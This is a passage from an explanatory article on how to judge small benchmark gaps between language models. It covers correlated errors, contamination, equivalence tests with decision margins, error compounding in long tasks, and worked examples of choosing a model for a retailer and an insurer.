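The last two rows have the same score correlation because a wrong answer scores 0 whichever option the model picked. They differ in how often the models pick the same option when both are wrong. If a question has *k* options and each model picks at random among the wrong ones, two wrong answers match 1/(*k* − 1) of the time, which is 33% for four options.

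The last column is a measure from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, who call it CAPA. It compares how often two models give the same answer with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\,\frac{1}{k-1}$$

Here *c<sub>obs</sub>* is the observed agreement, and *p<sub>1</sub>* and *p<sub>2</sub>* are the models' accuracies. In the middle row of the table, the models agree on 73.3% of questions, while unrelated models would agree on 65.3%. Kappa is therefore 8.0/34.7, or 0.23. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice. An older measure, error consistency, counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so it would count two models as identical even if they always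 gave different wrong answers.

Kappa is above zero in the middle row even though the models have no particular mistakes in common. It is calculated as if unrelated models failed on random questions, so questions that are hard for both models raise it. Agreement when both models are wrong avoids this problem. But a wrong option can tempt anyone, including students, and raise agreement between models that have nothing else in common, so neither measure can prove a common origin.

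### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured error correlation, the tendency of models to fail together or to give the same wrong answers. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fit 30 job descriptions.

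On the Open LLM Leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. On HELM, with four options, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Every pair of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance.

Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and many, such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, were long out of date when the study appeared.

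Kim and colleagues then used regression to find out which pairs agree most. For the leaderboards, the table gives agreement when both models are wrong. For the résumés, it gives the correlation between the models' errors, measured against human ratings:

| | Open LLM Leaderboard | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two average models from different companies | 40% | 60% | 0.65 |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02, not significant |
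| Same architecture | +7.6 points | not known | not known |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points | +0.09 |

More accurate models agree more in their errors, but the size of the effect depends on the data. On HELM, accuracy matters much more than whether two models come from the same company. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, accuracy matters slightly less than a shared company or architecture, and models of similar size also agree more.

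The architecture effect is hard to interpret. In these data, "architecture" is a label for the software that loads a model. Many of the models labelled Qwen 2 are outsiders' adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models, so they started with the same parameters and training. The 7.6 points therefore include the effect of shared training. Nearly all the models on the list are transformers, whatever their label.

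A company's name isn't a reliable guide to a model's origin either. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Errors in the answer key may be part of the reason more accurate models agree more often when they are marked wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 four-option questions have a wrong official answer, and two good models both give the true one. If both models also fail the same 200 other questions, and pick among the wrong options at random, they agree on 39% of the questions that both are marked wrong on. If they improve until they both fail only ten of those 200, the figure rises to 78%, even though their real errors are no more alike than before.

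Models sometimes agree on an answer that is marked wrong because the answer key is faulty. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found cases of this on MMLU-Pro, where all 37 models in the data missed the same 160 questions. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option, and in six of the seven the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. But such questions are rare, and the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard miss so many questions that faulty keys can't explain most of their agreement.

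Bradley also noticed that a model may pick certain wrong options regardless of the question. GPT-4o answered nine reading questions 1,200 times each without the passage they were about. On three of them, it picked the same wrong option more than 99% of the time, and on one of these three it kept picking that option even after Bradley removed the question too. If other models have learned similar biases from similar text, they will share such mistakes even if they don't lack the same knowledge.

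Goel and colleagues looked for the link between kappa and accuracy in 130 models with downloadable weights, released by about the end of 2024. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each only with models from other developers in the same group. On both MMLU-Pro and BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, kappa was higher in the more accurate groups. Kappa rose more steeply for instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, than for base models, which are trained only to predict text.

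Question difficulty is an unlikely explanation for this trend. It could have contributed, since the better models fail mostly on hard questions. But when Goel and colleagues split the questions by the share of models that answered them correctly, similarity was about the same at every level, with a slight rise for the hardest. This isn't an independent check, because the measure of difficulty comes from the same models' answers.

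### Three companies' forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest error correlations. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of a "yes" on 568 already settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors, measured as the probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), correlate at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Excluding 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raises the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro came out in 2024 and were well behind the best models by the time of the study.

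Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively a single forecaster with some noise. But subtracting the same outcome from every forecast is enough to make the errors correlate. Suppose every question is a coin toss and two forecasters each say 30% or 70% at random. They share no knowledge or bias, yet their errors correlate at 0.86, because every "yes" makes both forecasts too low and every "no" makes both too high.

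But luck can't explain all of the correlation. The Metaculus community's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.084, so unpredictable outcomes can't contribute more than that to the models' mean squared errors. Those were between 0.161 and 0.183. After subtracting the largest possible contribution from luck, the models' remaining errors correlate at about 0.5. Some of this correlation comes from missing information, since the community could follow the news and the models had only the question and its background. All three models also overestimate the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

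Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that range comes from other research and may be based on a different definition of error. The résumé result from Kim and colleagues has a similar problem, because a human rater's mistake on one résumé adds the same amount to every model's error. If these mistakes vary as much as the models' own errors, unrelated models will show a correlation of 0.5.

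### What shared errors do to a score table

Besides narrowing the spread between models, shared training can make a gap in the training data look like a hard task. Suppose four models average 60 overall but score 44, 45, 45 and 46 in reading. The table then shows a large task effect of −15 and almost no interaction. Whether reading is hard for AI in general or the four models' shared data lacks something can't be determined from these scores. If a fifth model with different training also averages 60 but scores 65 in reading, the low scores were partly due to a weakness of the first four.

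A higher correlation between two models' scores also makes a small gap easier to detect. In the earlier example of a paired comparison on 500 questions, the smallest significant gap was 3.9 points with a correlation of 0.6. With a correlation of 0.78, it would be 2.9 points. This threshold is the same whether the correlation comes from hard questions or from common training, and whether or not the models choose the same wrong option. The gap between similar models can therefore be tiny and still statistically significant.

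When a language model grades answers without an answer key, shared mistakes can change the measured gap between models. If the grader believes the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it will mark it correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. Goel and colleagues tested nine graders on 8,707 questions and found that, among models of equal accuracy, all nine gave higher marks to the ones more similar to themselves.

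When Qwen2.5-72B graded answers, it accepted 71% of those from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Favouritism may not explain the whole reversal, because the models could write out their reasoning only in the graded answers, and that may have helped Qwen2.5-7B more.

### How many models is it really?

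When all the models in a study do badly on a skill, it is tempting to count each one as separate evidence that the skill is hard for AI. Suppose each model's score is an estimate of how well AI models in general do on that skill, and that every estimate has variance *σ*² and every pair of estimates has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1 + (n-1)r\big]$$

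Independent estimates would give *σ*²/*n*. The average is therefore only as precise as one from a smaller number of independent models:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With Spiro's correlation of 0.78, four models count as only 1.2 independent models. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.3 here. Four models would count as 1.6 with a correlation of 0.5 and 2.5 with a correlation of 0.2.

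The formula assumes that all models are equally reliable and every pair is equally correlated. A set of two models from one company and two from others would break the second assumption, but the average correlation still gives a reasonable approximation.

Choosing the right correlation is harder. The right *r* is the correlation between the models' departures from what AI models in general would score. Models' raw scores on individual questions also correlate because some questions are hard for every model, but that shared difficulty is what we want to estimate, so it shouldn't count as error. Nobody has measured the right *r* for the skills in Jadhav and Danve's study, so 1.2 illustrates how much evidence can shrink and is not an estimate for their four models. Still, coming from different companies doesn't make the four models' results independent.

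The same reasoning applies to a stable ranking, except that the tasks must vary as well as the models. We would learn little about whether reading is hard for AI from ten more transformers trained on web text, but we might learn a lot from one system trained on very different material.

### Test questions in the training data

Training can also prepare a model for a particular test. The plainest case is contamination, where the test questions and their answers are in the training data. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and would otherwise score *p*, it scores

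$$p(1-c) + c$$

A model that would otherwise score 60% gains 4 points from memorising a tenth of the questions, more than the whole spread between the four models in Jadhav and Danve's study. If every model has memorised the same tenth, none gains an unfair lead, but the gaps between them shrink by a tenth.

Outsiders can seldom check for contamination. *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (2025) documents that most developers publish no figures on how much of a test was in the training data, and nobody else has access to that data. Even developers may miss test questions that appear in the training data in different words, because the usual search looks for identical strings of text.

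### Practice for the kind of task

A developer can also improve a score by training the model on the same kind of task, without using the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, treat this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but show that it can distort comparisons. They tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones.

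The researchers then trained all the models further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that most of it had come from earlier training on similar questions.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained a copy of each older model on the practice material, the copies beat the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, a lead similar to that of the newer models. The difference disappeared when they trained both the copies and the originals on more practice material.

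They also changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual format, where the evaluator checks which ending the model assigns the highest probability, newer models had no significant lead. They had a large lead when the prompt listed all the options and the model had to choose one, as in MMLU. Memorising the questions should help in either format, so the newer models had probably become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

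These results cover models from 2024 or earlier with up to 70 billion parameters, and they compare groups of models, so they don't show that any two particular models would score the same. They show that differences in preparation can produce gaps of three points and of 19 points.

### Giving every model the same practice

As a remedy, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same training before testing, a method known as train-before-test. Zhang and colleagues later used it to bring rankings on different benchmarks closer together. GSM8K and MathQA both test mathematics, yet they ranked the models differently without this training. With it, the agreement between the two rankings (Kendall's *τ*) rose from 0.55 to 0.84. For NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, the average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

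Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks on which the practice had gone wrong, for example because over a fifth of the models didn't improve. Leaving them out is a sensible precaution, but it favours benchmarks on which the method works. The result also depends on the practice material. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* reports that one small model's score on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the training set.

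That study avoids the choice by training on the test itself. The model first trains on one question with a known answer to learn the format. It then answers the remaining test questions many times, and the training rewards its most frequent answer to each, so the official answers aren't needed. Starting from a different example question changed the MATH500 score by less than a point. After this training, the rankings of models on GSM8K and MathQA agreed more closely, and the rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it continued to agree.

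The test-time training also removed most of the advantage of specialised mathematics models. Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra training for reasoning had beaten the original by 27 points on average, according to their developers' papers, and this gap almost vanished. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a version that had learned from a stronger model's answers, stayed ahead.

The study attributes the lost advantage to familiarity with the task, but rewarding a model's most common answer could also explain it. This teaches the model to give that answer every time, which, as explained above, can bring a model with a 60% chance of success level with one at 90%. Part of the 27 points may therefore have been a real difference in reliability, which matters to anyone who asks a question only once. The developers' figures also come from different test setups.

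Train-before-test is therefore the better comparison for someone who plans to train a model further. Someone who will use a model without further training needs the ordinary score, because the developer's preparation is part of what they will be using.

### Is it the data or the design?

Similar errors alone can't show whether shared data or shared architecture caused them. Two models from one company usually share both, along with the methods used to tune them. To separate the causes, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed.

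Goel and colleagues made a rough attempt with two Falcon 3 models from the same developer. One is a transformer and the other uses Mamba, a design that reads text in sequence and keeps a running summary. They compared both with transformers of similar accuracy from other companies:

| Pair | Kappa, base models | Kappa, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
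| Falcon Mamba and Llama or Mistral | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama or Mistral | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

Goel and colleagues infer that architecture may matter less than training data and tuning. The base models fit this, since the Falcon transformer and Falcon Mamba are more alike than any pair from different developers. The instruction-tuned models fit it less well, because the Falcon transformer is more similar to other companies' transformers than to Falcon Mamba. The comparison includes only one Mamba family, and the two Falcon models may not have had the same training data, so it can't establish whether the inference is right.

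In a much better controlled experiment, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*) trained 18 small models: six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models (RWKV is a modern recurrent network). All three designs received the same text in the same order. They then measured the probability each model gave to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences. From the 80th of 4,000 training steps onwards, the models' log probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more, even between different architectures.

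So architecture made little difference when the data was held fixed. But that doesn't prove that shared data makes models alike. Michaelov and colleagues also compared models trained on two different collections of English text and found that they all first learned how common each word is and then which words tend to follow which. A word's frequency, the few words before it and its similarity in meaning to the context explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. Any large sample of English would teach much the same patterns, so models could become alike without being trained on the same documents.

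The 0.93 correlation also partly reflects that the same words are hard for every model to predict. Every model gives common words a high probability and rare words a low one, and this alone produces a strong correlation. The models Michaelov and colleagues trained have under 200 million parameters and only predict words, so the experiment doesn't show whether large models with different architectures would make the same mistakes in mathematics or negotiation.

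### A measure of difficulty from outside

Most of these studies lack a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) has one for mathematics. It pairs 339 questions from South Korea's national college entrance exam with the official share of students who got each one wrong, based on hundreds of thousands of students. It also covers more recent models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

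The students' error rates explain only 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy across questions when the models answer immediately, and 18% when they reason first. They would explain most of it if the same questions were hard for everyone. Averaging over many models removes most of their individual quirks, so much of the remaining variation probably comes from difficulty that models share with one another but not with students.

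Shared training is only one possible source of it. Many questions include diagrams, which are an obstacle for models but not for students, and some models had only a machine-made transcript of the page. The 18% may also be low because several models solve nearly everything when they reason, which leaves little variation to explain.

Park and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing scores on older exams with scores on the November 2024 exam, which took place after GPT-5's training data ended. GPT-5 did no worse on the new exam. This is evidence against large-scale memorisation, but each exam year contributes only about 30 questions, so the check could easily miss a loss of a few points.

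Some pairs of models had nearly the same accuracy but failed on different questions. One model failed mainly on questions that students found hard, while the other solved many of those and failed on easier ones. A table of averages would not show this difference, which gives a teacher who needs reliable answers to routine exercises good reason to prefer the first model.

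## When does a small gap matter for a decision?

Even a statistically significant difference between two models can be too small to act on. We also have to know how large a gap would change which model we choose.

### The smallest gap that matters

The smallest gap that matters is the smallest one that would change a decision, and it is chosen before anyone looks at the scores. Statisticians call it the smallest effect size of interest. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, give the example of a school district testing a reading app. Before the trial, the district decides that a gain of less than 0.2 standard deviations wouldn't justify the licences and the teachers' time. If it chose the threshold after the trial, it could pick one that gave the answer it wanted.

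When the better model costs more, we can calculate the threshold. If it costs *c* more per task and each failure costs *L*, its lead pays for itself only above

$$m = \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose the better model costs 2 cents more per email, and fixing a bad draft costs 40 cents in staff time. The better model then pays for itself only if it leads by at least 5 points. If a bad email cost $20, a lead of a tenth of a point would be enough.

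Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, does a similar calculation for agents that handle customer service conversations, using two models that have long been superseded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded more often in the test than o4-mini but cost more. By Huang's figures, Claude is worth the extra cost only if a failure costs more than about $19. That figure is rough because Huang couldn't establish from the test which model was better.

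Researchers who have no particular user in mind tend to pick a round number. Huang uses 2 points when nothing better is available, and *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) gives the same figure as an example for MMLU. This convention helps screen out trivial leads, but one threshold can't suit both the case where a failure costs 40 cents and the case where it costs $20.

### Testing whether two models are close enough

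To show that two models are equivalent for some purpose, we have to rule out every gap large enough to matter. The standard method is two one-sided tests. One checks that A's lead over B is less than the margin *m*, and the other checks that B's lead over A is less than *m*. If both succeed at the 5% level, the models count as equivalent. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval of the difference lies within the margin:

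$$-m < \text{gap} - 1.645\,SE \quad\text{and}\quad \text{gap} + 1.645\,SE < m$$

*SE* is the standard error of the paired difference. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error. Lakens (2017) recommends the method to psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. A benchmark that is too short can't show equivalence, because its interval is too wide to fit inside the margin.

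With a margin of 2 points, four invented comparisons come out like this:

| Measured lead | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 to 7.4 | 3.0 to 7.0 | Different and important |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 1.7 | Different but unimportant |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | −1.3 to 1.9 | −1.0 to 1.6 | Equivalent |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | −0.9 to 6.9 | −0.3 to 6.3 | Undecided |

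For anyone with a 2-point margin, a 5-point lead matters because even the low end of its interval is above 2. The 1-point lead is statistically significant, since its 95% interval excludes zero, but the models are still equivalent within that margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports, for example, that ReAct, a scaffold in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, lowered the average safety score of six models by 0.8 points. The drop was statistically significant but equivalent to zero within a preregistered margin of 2 points.

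The data don't show which model is ahead when the lead is 0.3 points, but they show that the difference hardly matters. The eight similar systems in Aledhari and colleagues' study are equivalent in this sense, since all 28 pairs fall within a margin of 5 points. For the 3-point lead in the last row, the true difference could be zero or three times the margin. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on software tasks is just as unclear, with a 90% interval from −1.0 to 8.2.

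Sometimes we know which model leads but not whether the lead is large enough to matter. A 3-point lead with a standard error of 1.2 has a 90% interval from 1.0 to 5.0, which excludes zero but includes the margin. Huang's procedure counts this as a win because it requires only that the interval exclude zero and the measured lead be at least as large as the margin. That is reasonable if the choice is easy to reverse, but the whole interval should be above the margin if it is not.

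Huang applied the 2-point margin to the ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified and found a stable winner in only five of the 45 pairs. Huang labels 39 of the others "underpowered", but the label covers both undecided pairs and pairs whose gap is reliably small. More tasks would help only with the undecided pairs. Huang also weighted the 12 software projects equally, regardless of how many tasks each had, which probably made the results less precise. One entry's score has a 95% interval 14 points wide, about twice the width the ordinary formula gives for 500 equally weighted tasks.

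### What it takes to show equivalence

If two models are truly equal, and *d* is the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right, an 80% chance of showing equivalence takes about

$$n = \left(\frac{2.93}{m}\right)^2 d$$

questions. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured *d* for models and their compressed copies, which need less memory. A typical value on MMLU is 14%, so a margin of 2 points takes about 3,000 questions and a margin of 1 point takes 12,000. Singh gives 2,164 for the 2-point margin, but that many questions would give only a 60% chance of success, because either of the two tests can fail. Models from different companies usually disagree on more questions than a model and its copy do, so they need longer tests still.

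Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None had set a numerical margin in advance.

Two models can have exactly the same average and still not be interchangeable. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right. That could matter to a company that has already checked the original's answers to its most common questions.

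### Rare errors and long chains of steps

A gap of one percentage point matters most when accuracy is close to 100%. A model that is right 99% of the time makes half as many errors as one that is right 98% of the time, so the staff who correct them have half as much work. Going from 60% to 61% removes only one error in 40.

The difference grows when a task has many steps and every step has to be right. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing *N* steps without an error is *p<sup>N</sup>*. Over 100 steps, this is 37% for a model with 99% accuracy per step and 13% for one with 98%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level *s*:

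$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

When a task requires every step to be correct, the chance of success falls to one half after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 34 steps at 98%. In one experiment, models had to look up numbers and keep a running total. GPT-5 managed over 2,100 steps in a single response and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. By the same calculation, a difference of less than 0.2 points in accuracy per step would be enough to produce that fivefold difference.

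The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that steps are independent, and that one error makes the whole task fail. Any of these assumptions can be false for a real task.

Errors may cluster in a few tasks. Suppose one model gets every step right on 99% of tasks and every step wrong on the rest, and another does the same with 98%. Their per-step accuracies are still 99% and 98%, but their success rates over 100 steps are also 99% and 98%, so the gap stays at one percentage point.

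An agent may also recover from an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4, using the SWE-agent harness, eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its code edits. That rate fell to 57.2% after a failed edit, so errors were often recoverable but made eventual success less likely.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors lead to more errors. They inserted wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns and found that the more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. For models that didn't, a small advantage in accuracy can grow faster than the formula predicts on tasks where some errors are acceptable, because fewer early errors also lead to fewer later ones.

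*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares the formula's predictions with the results of ten models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% on tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The study attributes the shortfall to agents persisting in their errors. However, the formula underestimated the average over all ten models, which fell from 76.3% to 50.5% when the prediction was about 34%.

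The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar proposal in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent fails at a constant rate and has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, later concluded that the rate of failure probably falls during a task. The later analyses use the curve

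$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^\kappa}$$

where *S* is the chance of getting as far as *t* without failing, *s* sets the time scale, and *κ* is 1 for a constant failure rate. For leading models, the estimates of *κ* lie between 0.6 and 0.9. If *κ* were 0.7, models with 99% and 98% success on the first step would complete 100 steps 78% and 60% of the time. The gap would be 17 points instead of 23.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the failure rate across a mix of tasks can fall over time even if the risk within each task never changes. Agents fail early on the hard tasks, so the tasks still running later are mostly easy. Someone who needs to know how a small gap grows over a particular long task should therefore run the whole task many times with both models.

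### When a setting or one skill matters more

A small gap matters less when the user controls something with a much larger effect. In the customer service tests that Huang analysed, giving an agent four attempts and counting any success raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points. A user who can recognise a successful attempt gains far more from retries than from choosing a model with a 3-point lead. But if retries help both models equally, the 3-point gap remains, so it makes sense to choose the settings first and then compare the models.

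The effect of a setting is a stronger objection to relying on a small gap when it changes which method ranks higher. Singh compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both use a sample of text to adjust the model. In five of eight comparisons, drawing a different random sample from the same source reversed their order, so those leads are not a reason to prefer either method.

The average gap also matters little if one model is far better at the user's own task. In Aledhari and colleagues' study, Claude's answers were closer to the experts' than Gemini's were, but by only 2.4 points on average. Claude led by 36.8 points on professional knowledge, though that category had only 12 questions, and Gemini led by 13.8 points on reasoning.

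### How many months is a small gap?

Another way to judge a gap is by how long it would take to close. Epoch AI's general index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic released the first on 20 June 2024, and OpenAI released the second 13.6 months later, on 7 August 2025. That is a gain of about 1.5 points a month, and at that rate a 3-point gap would take about two months to close.

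These two models may not represent the usual pace, because scores jumped during this period when the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI also fitted a line through the scores of reasoning models that set a record on release, and it rises by 14 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 3 points takes 2.6 months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that scores had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024 and about 8 a year before then, so the number of months that 3 points represent depends on the period used.

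The scores themselves are even less certain. In data from 1 September 2026, the top four models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) were within 1.4 points of one another, which is about one month. The 90% interval for each score extends about 3 points either way, which is at least two months. Some of that uncertainty cancels when we compare two models, but probably not enough to tell which of the four was ahead.

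A gap of two months can still matter in practice. When Epoch AI launched the index, a model that scored 5 points higher could complete tasks roughly twice as long. By that rule, a model with a 3-point lead can complete tasks about one and a half times as long. Someone with a deadline this week might need to pay for that lead, but others may be able to wait two or three months for the next release.

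Points on an ordinary benchmark don't convert this way. The 3.6-point gap between the SAFI models is on a different scale, and nobody has measured how fast SAFI scores rise.

### A procedure for judging a gap

The following steps put the checks in order. Each one can end the inquiry.

1. Decide what the model is for and how large a lead would change the choice. If no plausible lead would change it, for example because only one model meets a legal requirement, there is no need to compare scores.
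2. Look at the scores for each task. If the test doesn't cover the intended use, stop and find one that does. If it does, use the scores on those tasks from here on.
3. Check for ceilings and floors. If nearly every task is one that all the models solve or none can, stop and look for tasks of a more suitable difficulty. If only a few failures separate the models, read them, and stop if the answer key is wrong.
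4. Compute the 90% paired interval. If it lies inside the margin and the test used the same setup as the real work, stop and choose on price or convenience. If it extends both inside and outside the margin, stop until there are more questions.
5. Change the tasks and their weights. If another selection that suits the use equally well puts a different model ahead, the test has no clear leader.
6. Change the prompt, the harness and the budget. If the lead disappears in a setup the user could equally well adopt, settle on the setup before choosing the model.
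7. Look for common origins. If the grader is related to one of the models, or one of them trained on the test questions, stop and repeat the test with another grader or new questions.
8. If the lead has survived all this and its whole interval is above the margin, choose the leader.

Huang's procedure is similar. It first checks whether both agents have results on the tasks that matter, then whether different graders pick different winners, then precision, and then the weights. It reports the first problem found. Checking the grader before the interval makes sense when expert grades are already available, but regrading usually takes more work than computing an interval.

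### One table and two decisions

Suppose models A, B and C each answer the same 2,000 questions, 400 on each of five office skills:

| Skill | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting figures | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| Summarising | 88 | 87 | 85 |
| Drafting emails | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Spreadsheets | 75 | 73 | 71 |
| Translation | 64 | 62 | 61 |
| *Average* | 82.0 | 80.6 | 79.0 |

Model A leads model C by 3 points overall, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the models rank in the same order on every skill. B and C cost the same, while A costs 2 cents more for each email or extracted figure.

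A retailer wants drafts of emails that its staff will check. A bad draft costs 40 cents to fix, so A must lead B by 5 points to be worth its price. On the email questions, A alone succeeds on 26 and B alone on 22. A's lead is 1 point, with a 90% interval from −1.8 to 3.8, which is entirely within the 5-point margin. The retailer tested the models with its own prompts, so it can stop at step 4 and turn A down. It then picks B over C, because B costs no more, even though B's lead over C may be luck.

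An insurer wants to extract 20 figures from each claim file without checking them. A costs 40 cents more per file than B, and correcting a faulty file later costs $5, so A has to get at least 8 percentage points more of the files entirely right to justify its price. The insurer drops C because it costs the same as B and scores lower. If errors are independent, A will get 82% of files entirely right and B will get 67%. However, only six extraction questions separate the two models. The insurer reads them and finds no mistakes in the answer key, but the 90% interval for A's lead in accuracy on individual figures runs from 0 to 2 points. The 8-point margin for whole files is equivalent to a lead of about half a point on individual figures, which falls inside that interval, so the choice is undecided at step 4.

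More single questions would help but wouldn't show whether errors cluster, so the insurer runs both models on 200 complete files from past claims, in the software it will use. A gets 165 right and B gets 136, so A leads by 14.5 percentage points. Only A succeeds on 41 files and only B on 12, which gives a 90% interval for the lead of 8.8 to 20.2 points, all above the margin.

A also leads on each main type of claim and with a second prompt. The insurer compares the extracted figures with its own unpublished records, so neither a biased grader nor memorised answers can explain the lead. The insurer chooses A. It had considered using B to check A's work, but B is also wrong on 23 of the 35 files that A gets wrong, so the insurer would first have to find out whether the two models make the same mistakes on those files.

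If the errors had come from a few badly scanned files that both models got wrong, A's lead might have been only a point or two. The insurer would then have chosen B, even with the same table of scores.
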